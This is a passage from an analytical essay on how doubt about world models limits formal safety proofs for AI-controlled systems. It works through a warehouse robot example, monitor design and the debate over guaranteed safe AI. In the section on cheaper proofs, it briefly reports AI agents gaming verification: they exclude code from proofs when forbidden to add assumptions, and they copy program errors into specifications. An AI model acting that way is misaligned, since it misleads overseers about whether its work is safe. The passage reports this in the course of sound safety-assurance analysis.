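Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, studied a related design in which either of two channels can make the system safe. Channel A is complex and will eventually fail, while Channel B is so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect. The idea came from Sizewell B's software protection system and its simpler hardware backup.

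Let *a* be the probability that A fails on a demand, and *b* the probability that B is imperfect. If both numbers are known, the system fails with probability at most *a* × *b*:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
2. If B is perfect, it never fails, so the system can fail only if B is imperfect.
3. Assume pessimistically that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The system then fails whenever A fails and B is imperfect.
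4. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B and does not vary from one demand to the next. Given *a*, it says nothing about whether A will fail this time, so the two probabilities multiply.

Engineers cannot make the same calculation from the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels, because some demands are harder than others, and a demand that defeats one channel is more likely to defeat the other. Experiments confirmed that independently written programs do not fail independently.

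In practice, nobody knows *a* and *b*, and an assessor's beliefs about them are usually linked. If A fails during testing, the assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood what the system was supposed to do, which could have affected B too. When doubts about A and B rise and fall together like this, the expected value of *a* × *b* is higher than the product of their expected values.

Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared causes into one number, C, and assume that the system always fails if a shared fault exists. The limit on the failure probability is then

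C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates of *a* and *b* when there is no shared fault. With C at 1 in 100,000, P_A at 1 in 1,000 and P_B at 1 in 100, the result is about 0.00002. Half of it comes from C. If both estimates improved to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just above 1 in 100,000. British nuclear assessors impose a limit of this size on claims about shared causes, which in effect says that some doubt about them will always remain.

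Littlewood and Povyakalo developed another approach, which multiplies the claims and adds the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that *a* is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that *b* is, can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 100 million. This holds however the doubts are linked, but it leaves up to 15% doubt about a very strong claim.

Littlewood and Rushby treat a proof about channel B only as evidence that *b* is low, because the specification may be flawed. They suggest that values of *b* between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible for highly assured software. Zhao and colleagues extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" second channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

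For a continuously running system with a monitor, Littlewood and Rushby replace C with the rate of failures caused by anything the system and the monitor share. Suppose the warehouse monitor has a 10% chance of being imperfect. If it shares nothing with the system, the risk is 0.0005 × 0.1, or 0.00005, about the same as for the monitor that averts 90% of collisions. But if it relies on the robots' own sensors, dust can blind it too. The dust risk of 0.0001 then remains, and only the other 0.0004 is multiplied by 0.1, so the total is about 0.00014, which misses the target.

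### Monitors that check the wrong thing

A monitor can fail even when its software works as intended. In February 2005, engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. The computer controlling fuel transfer could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could have warned the crew, but the warning system ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers made this rule to avoid false alarms. They argue that a monitor should check conditions taken directly from the safety case. Here it could have checked whether the fuel was properly distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

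In May 1997, an Airbus A300 on American Airlines Flight 903 stalled and began to roll violently. A monitor was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as faulty data, because its designers considered such a roll physically implausible. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to regain control. The monitor worked as specified, but the specification relied on a false assumption about how an aircraft can move.

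A monitor of a world model therefore relies on a small world model of its own, and the assessor has to check whether that model is adequate too. Its adequacy matters most where a false alarm is dangerous. If the warehouse monitor misclassifies a shiny floor as wet and slows the robots, the company loses some deliveries. But a false alarm that makes a robot stop suddenly in front of a moving forklift may injure someone, and the assessor has to include that risk in the total.

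## Deciding whether doubt about the model swamps the proof

Model risk makes up 99.8% of the total risk in the warehouse, so a tighter proof would hardly reduce the total. The existing proof, however, has cut the risk by about 90%. If an assessor says that doubt about the world model has swamped the proof, readers could wrongly conclude that the company gained nothing from having one.

### Whether a tighter bound would help

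Suppose the engineers tightened the proved bound a thousandfold, from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000,000. The total risk would fall by 0.2%. Changing the other figures has a much larger effect:

| Change | Collision risk per shift | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000501 | |
| Proved bound 1,000 times lower | 0.000500 | −0.2% |
| Proved bound 10 times higher | 0.000510 | +1.7% |
| Proved bound 100 times higher | 0.000595 | +19% |
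| Doubt halved | 0.000251 | −50% |
| Risk with an inadequate model halved | 0.000251 | −50% |

Tightening the bound stops paying off at around the point where the two terms of the risk formula are equal. Write "harm" for the risk per shift if the model is inadequate. The terms are equal when

(1 − doubt) × bound = doubt × harm,

which gives a crossover value of

bound = doubt × harm ÷ (1 − doubt).

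For the warehouse, the crossover is 0.0005 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.0005. Even a perfect proof could only halve the total risk if the current bound were at the crossover, and could remove at most 9% of it if the bound were ten times lower. The warehouse's bound is already about 500 times below the crossover.

The crossover changes as the assessor learns more about the model. If doubt fell to 0.01%, the crossover would be 1 in 1,000,000, equal to the proved bound, and a tighter proof would be useful again.

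The same formula shows how much doubt the company can afford. The total meets the target when

doubt ≤ (target − bound) ÷ (harm − bound),

which is 0.000099 ÷ 0.009999, or 0.99%. With a proved bound of zero, the limit would be 1%. The company therefore has to reduce its doubt from 5% to about 1%, and a better proof would make almost no difference to that requirement.

### Whether the proof was worth having

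To find out what the proof has achieved, the assessor has to compare the verified planner with what the company would otherwise use. Suppose that is the unverified planner, and that it is just as dangerous as the verified one if the model is inadequate. Its total risk is

0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00525,

about ten times the risk with the proof. The general formula for the proof's benefit follows in three steps:

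1. Without the proof, the risk is (1 − doubt) × unverified risk + doubt × harm.
2. With the proof, it is at most (1 − doubt) × bound + doubt × harm.
3. The model risk is the same in both, so it cancels when we subtract. The benefit is at least (1 − doubt) × (unverified risk − bound).

In the warehouse this is 0.95 × 0.004999, or about 0.00475 per shift. The benefit shrinks as doubt grows, but slowly:

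| Doubt | Risk with the proof | Risk without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000011 | 0.00501 | 455 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.00505 | 50 |
| 5% | 0.0005 | 0.00525 | 10 |
| 20% | 0.0020 | 0.0060 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.0050 | 0.0075 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 0.0090 | 0.0095 | 1.06 |

At 20% doubt, the proof still removes two thirds of the risk, although tightening it further would be pointless.

The assumption that both planners are equally dangerous when the model is inadequate may overstate the proof's benefit, because a verified planner tends to rely on the model's errors. If the unverified planner's risk stays at 0.5% however wrong the model is, the benefit drops from 0.00475 to 0.0045, and the verified planner is the more dangerous of the two if doubt about the model exceeds 50%.

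### When a proof adds almost nothing

At 90% doubt, the proof removes only about 5% of the risk. Doubt that high is realistic for some claims. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson considers a proof that a chatbot's answers will not spread misinformation. Someone who receives an answer might post it on social media, quote it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the modeller can't know in advance which people's minds the model would have to include.

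A proof also adds little if the system was already safe inside the model. Suppose the unverified planner's risk with an adequate model had been only 2 in 1,000,000 per shift. The proof would then reduce the total risk by less than 1 in 1,000,000, and the model risk of 0.0005 would remain. The assessor can check for this by simulating the unverified planner in the world model before paying for a proof.

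The benefit formula also assumes that the proof does not change anyone's behaviour. If the company is so reassured by the proof that it cancels the remaining braking trials, and doubt ends up at 10% instead of 5%, the risk doubles to 0.001. That is still about a fifth of the risk with the unverified planner. Doubt would have to reach 52% before the proof left the company worse off.

Complacency can do more damage if the company had a safer alternative. Without a proof, it might have kept people out of the robots' area, at a risk of, say, 1 in 100,000 per shift. If the proof persuades the company to let people in, the risk rises fiftyfold.

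### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Supporters and critics of guaranteed safe AI agree that its proofs are relative to a model but disagree about how much that matters. The risk formula can settle some of their arguments.

Hatfield-Dodds complains in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework has "just moved" the safety problem "around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

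This is half right. The proof does not change the model risk, doubt × harm, but it does remove a different and larger risk. If the company skipped the proof and studied the warehouse until it had no doubt about the model, the unverified planner would still carry a risk of 0.5% per shift, 50 times the target, unless the study also led to a better planner. Once the bound is well below the crossover, however, Hatfield-Dodds is right about where the next month's work should go.

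The same test applies to Dickson's Mars example, where perfect software would reduce the share of missions that fail from 50% to 40%. In the warehouse, the proof removes 90% of the risk because most collisions would come from the planner's bad choices, which the model describes correctly. Dickson's figure therefore applies only to Mars missions, and an assessor has to work out the corresponding figure for each system.

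Dickson argues that doubt will stay high for the AI threats people fear most, because nobody can model them well enough. To predict how a new virus would affect someone, Dickson says, a model would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Data are also a problem, since Google researchers took several years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. Dickson adds that no self-driving car comes with a proof that it won't crash, even though companies have had a strong incentive to produce one.

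One commenter on Dickson's essay replied that the supporters had proposed something narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. That claim needs a model of the machine but not of the body, so there could be much less doubt about it. However, the guarantee would not cover pathogens missing from the list.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who co-wrote the framework paper with Dalrymple, defended this strategy in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be provably safe. Mechanical, electrical and chemical engineers already have experimentally tested formal models and design rules. Another commenter answered that one can prove what a program does, but not that it causes no damage elsewhere. A series of innocent-looking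 requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet, and no proof checker contains a description of every such server.

Each seems right about a different claim. Whether "No robot hits a person in this building" is true depends on floors, sensors and the people nearby. Whether "Nothing the robots do ever leads to anyone being hurt" is true also depends on traffic outside, the contents of the parcels and much else. The company can reduce doubt about the first claim to a few per cent but has no obvious way to do so for the second.

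Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection about models with three arguments. The first is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions, and a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit. This is true, but it shows only that other strategies also involve some doubt, not that they involve the same amount. Field trials assume that the trial conditions resemble ordinary shifts, but they do not assume a particular slip rate. Making assumptions explicit also makes tests of them much easier to plan, but it doesn't reduce doubt until somebody runs those tests.

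They also argue that if an AI system is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans, then accurate enough world models must be possible. This shows at most that such a model could exist. It might exist only inside the AI system, in a form nobody can read, and an assessor who can't inspect the model has no grounds for trusting it.

Their most useful argument is for sound overapproximation, which gives up precision for a model that is less likely to be wrong. The formula shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose the engineers widen the warehouse model to allow for wetter floors and thicker dust, which raises the proved bound tenfold to 1 in 100,000 and lowers doubt from 5% to 2%. If the errors the wider model now covers are as dangerous as the average model error, the total risk falls from 0.0005 to about 0.0002. Even if the bound rose a hundredfold, the total would be 0.0003.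 A company whose bound is far below the crossover should therefore accept a weaker bound in return for a model it has better reason to believe.

Supporters have also changed which systems they want to verify first. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, describes the Safeguarded AI programme's move from controllers for physical systems towards a wider range that includes software and hardware verification. The leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems. Dalrymple attributed the change to faster AI progress than expected and to quicker feedback in information technology. The change also favours systems whose surroundings are easier to describe.

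In the best case, the environment is itself a program. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) considers symbolic environments in which the same verified code can serve as both the AI's planning model and the environment it acts in. It concludes that the gap between model and world then lies entirely in the specification and in perception, meaning the translation of real things into symbols. A warehouse has no such code to copy, so a model of it can also be wrong about how things move.

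### Whether writing a proof reveals errors in the model

So far, doubt about the model has stayed fixed while the engineers worked on the proof. But writing a proof forces people to examine the model closely, which may reduce their doubt.

There is some evidence that doubt about the model does swamp the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe a proof about xv6, a small operating-system kernel. In place of a world model, they use a formal description of a computer. They took the processor part from the organisation that maintains the RISC-V processor standard and added their own models of memory, devices and power failures. During the work they found 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the standard processor description. The proof still depends on the corrected description being accurate, but they have better reason to trust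 it than before.

A proof attempt is much better at revealing errors that make a model too pessimistic, which tend to block the proof, than the dangerous errors that make it too optimistic. If the warehouse model made braking distances ten times too long, the proof would probably fail, and somebody would look for the reason. But leaving out the wet strip by the loading doors would only make the proof easier.

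*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports faults of the dangerous kind in security software that AI agents had written and verified. In one program, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for an encryption key. Every proof step passed because nobody had specified that part of the standard, and the program's first contact with another computer succeeded. The error appeared only when the program exchanged encrypted data with independently written software. Another program was correct for the smallest version of an encryption scheme but wrong for the larger ones, and only the official test data for those versions revealed it. Both errors were found by comparing the software with something outside the proof, which for a world model means comparing it with the warehouse.

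Suppose that while writing the warehouse proof, the engineers found and corrected a fifth of the errors that would make the model inadequate. Doubt would fall from 5% to 4%, and the risk to about 0.0004. To meet the target, they would have to find and correct four fifths of these errors. That seems unlikely, because the biggest contributions to the risk come from a wet floor and dust, and the proof could succeed even if the modellers overlooked both. If the assessor chose the 5% after seeing the finished proof, that figure already accounts for whatever the engineers learned from writing it.

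Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem limits what the computer may display but doesn't require it to display anything, so a kernel that did nothing would satisfy it. They therefore also ran the system to check that it produces output. Similarly, a planner that never moves a robot would satisfy the warehouse's collision claim.

### What cheaper proofs change

Formal proofs used to take so much labor that few companies had to ask whether they had proved too much. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that the original proof of the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, or about half a person-day per line. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the 6,657 lines of xv6 in 102 days, with AI agents writing the proofs. That is about 0.03 person-days per line, even if both researchers worked on it every day. The two proofs cover different properties, so the comparison is rough, but the labor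 required has clearly fallen a lot.

Philipp's estimate is similar. A junior developer needed about six weeks to write and verify one encryption program, while supervising an AI agent on a comparable task took about six hours. Allowing for review and preparation, Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving in supervision, based on this single comparison.

Suppose the warehouse company used to spend 240 hours on the proof and 240 hours on checking the world model. If the proof now takes six hours, checking the model accounts for 98% of the work, even though it still takes 240 hours. Kleppmann predicts that the difficulty will move to defining the specification correctly. For a system that acts in the physical world, it will also move to the world model. AI agents can help check the model by reading accident reports or suggesting hazards, but someone still has to test how a robot brakes on a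 wet floor.

The company could use some of the saving for more proofs. It could ask for the collision bound at slip rates of 2%, 5% and 20%, or drop one assumption at a time to see which ones the claim needs. If the bound still holds without an assumption, the assessor can stop worrying about it. Philipp suggests having independent agents write several versions of a program from the same standard, which used to be too expensive. Comparing several independently written world models would show where the modellers disagree, but not what they have all missed.

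The remaining effort also has to go into checking more than the model's predictions. Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), agrees with Zou that accurate prediction is not enough to show safety. Errors can enter through observations, memory, predictions of movement, the evaluation of plans, the execution of actions, or later updates. The warehouse model might predict walking speeds perfectly while the planner loses track of a person who has stepped behind a rack. A test of walking speeds would not reveal this, so the company has to test the model and planner together.

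When proofs are easy to produce, there is a further risk if one AI system writes both the thing to be verified and the standard for judging it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) describes a test in which language models wrote specifications for both correct and faulty programs. Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a well-formed specification that matched the real requirement. In a smaller number of cases, the verifier accepted the faulty program, usually because the language model had copied the program's mistake into the specification rather than because the specification was too weak.

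An AI system that writes both the planner and the world model could produce a model in which its own planner looks safe. Banning one trick may not prevent this. When Philipp forbade agents to add unproved assumptions, they began to exclude pieces of code from the proof. The company should therefore have someone other than the planner's author build the world model, and have people check it against the site.

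Kleppmann looks forward to a time when nobody has to read AI-written code, because a proof shows that the code meets its specification. That may be reasonable for code, but if the company also stopped examining its world models, its doubt about them would grow even as its proofs improved.

### Making the decision

The warehouse assessor should give the company a range for doubt instead of a single figure. Suppose one engineer puts the doubt at 0.5% and another at 10%. The risk is then between 0.00005 and 0.001 per shift. The decision changes at a doubt of 0.99%, which lies between the two estimates. If both estimates were above 0.99%, the company would know it had to change something. If both were below it, further work on the model would not affect the decision.

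Total risk rises in direct proportion to doubt, so the risk for the next shift depends on the average doubt across the range, weighted by likelihood. A company that chooses the lower end because the range includes the critical value will understate that risk. If the true figure is either 0.5% or 10%, the assessor would have to be about 95% sure of the lower one for the average to stay below 0.99%.

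The critical value also depends on how dangerous an inadequate model would be:

| Risk per shift if the model is inadequate | Highest doubt that meets the target |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.2% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 0.99% |
| 5% | 0.20% |
| 100% | 0.0099% |

At 5% doubt about the model, the decision would change if the assessor could show that the risk if the model is inadequate is about 0.2% instead of 1%. Showing this may be easier than reducing the doubt.

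If experts disagree about both figures, the assessor should multiply each expert's two figures together, then average the products. Suppose one expert gives a doubt of 1% and a harm of 0.1%, and another gives 10% and 2%. Their average model risk is about 0.1%, but multiplying their average doubt by their average harm gives only about 0.06%.

Under Bloomfield and Rushby's demanding rule, investigation of an assurance argument can stop when the argument's soundness is *indefeasible*, meaning that no credible new information would change the assessment. The company can apply the same test to its decision. If results from a rainy day could plausibly reverse the decision, the company should first test on a wet floor, either by waiting for rain or by hosing the floor down.

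With the warehouse figures as they stand, the robots should not run yet. The model risk is 0.0005, and the target leaves room for only about 0.0001. Whatever the company does next has to remove about four fifths of the model risk. There are several ways to do that:

- **Validate the model.** Braking trials on the wet strip, the largest item in the model risk, would either almost remove that item or show that the robots need to avoid the strip. They are the obvious first step because they are cheap.
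- **Add a second line of argument.** This works if it would mislead the assessor in fewer than about a fifth of the cases where the model is inadequate, and if those cases are no more dangerous than the rest.
- **Monitor the model's assumptions.** The monitor and its backup would have to avert at least 80% of the collisions that an inadequate model would cause.
- **Narrow the use.** The company could close the strip, slow the robots in dust or keep people out of some aisles. Closing the strip alone would be borderline, and the inputs are rough, so the company should add another restriction.
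- **Refuse.** If none of these measures is enough, the company should keep people and robots apart or not use the robots.

The company can also combine measures. Two measures that each remove 60% of the model risk would together leave 16% of it if they fail independently, which would meet the target. If dust makes both fail, more than 16% would remain.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest also narrowing the use by approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. For the warehouse, renewal should include a new inspection of the building as well as a new run of the proof checker, since the proof will still be valid even after the floor has worn smooth.

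If the company uses the same world model in 100 similar warehouses, an error in it could affect all of them at once. There would be a 5% chance of about one collision per shift across the company, and a 95% chance of at most one per 10,000 shifts. Starting with one warehouse would limit the damage if the model is wrong. It would also provide some evidence about the other 99, as long as their floors and working habits are similar.

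Refusing to deploy the robots also carries risk, because people would still have to move the goods. If human forklift drivers hit a person once in 1,000 shifts, robots with a 0.0005 chance of doing so per shift would be twice as safe, even though they would miss the target by a factor of five. The company could then argue for a looser target, but it should do so openly rather than lower its estimate of doubt to meet the current one.

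When a harm can't be risked in a trial, any plausible amount of validation may be too little. If nobody can rule out that an inadequate model would lead straight to disaster, the assessor has to use the last row of the table. To meet the warehouse's target, doubt about the model would then have to be below about 1 in 10,000, and a target for mass deaths would be far stricter. An assessor who can't defend a figure that low should refuse approval, even if the proved bound is zero.
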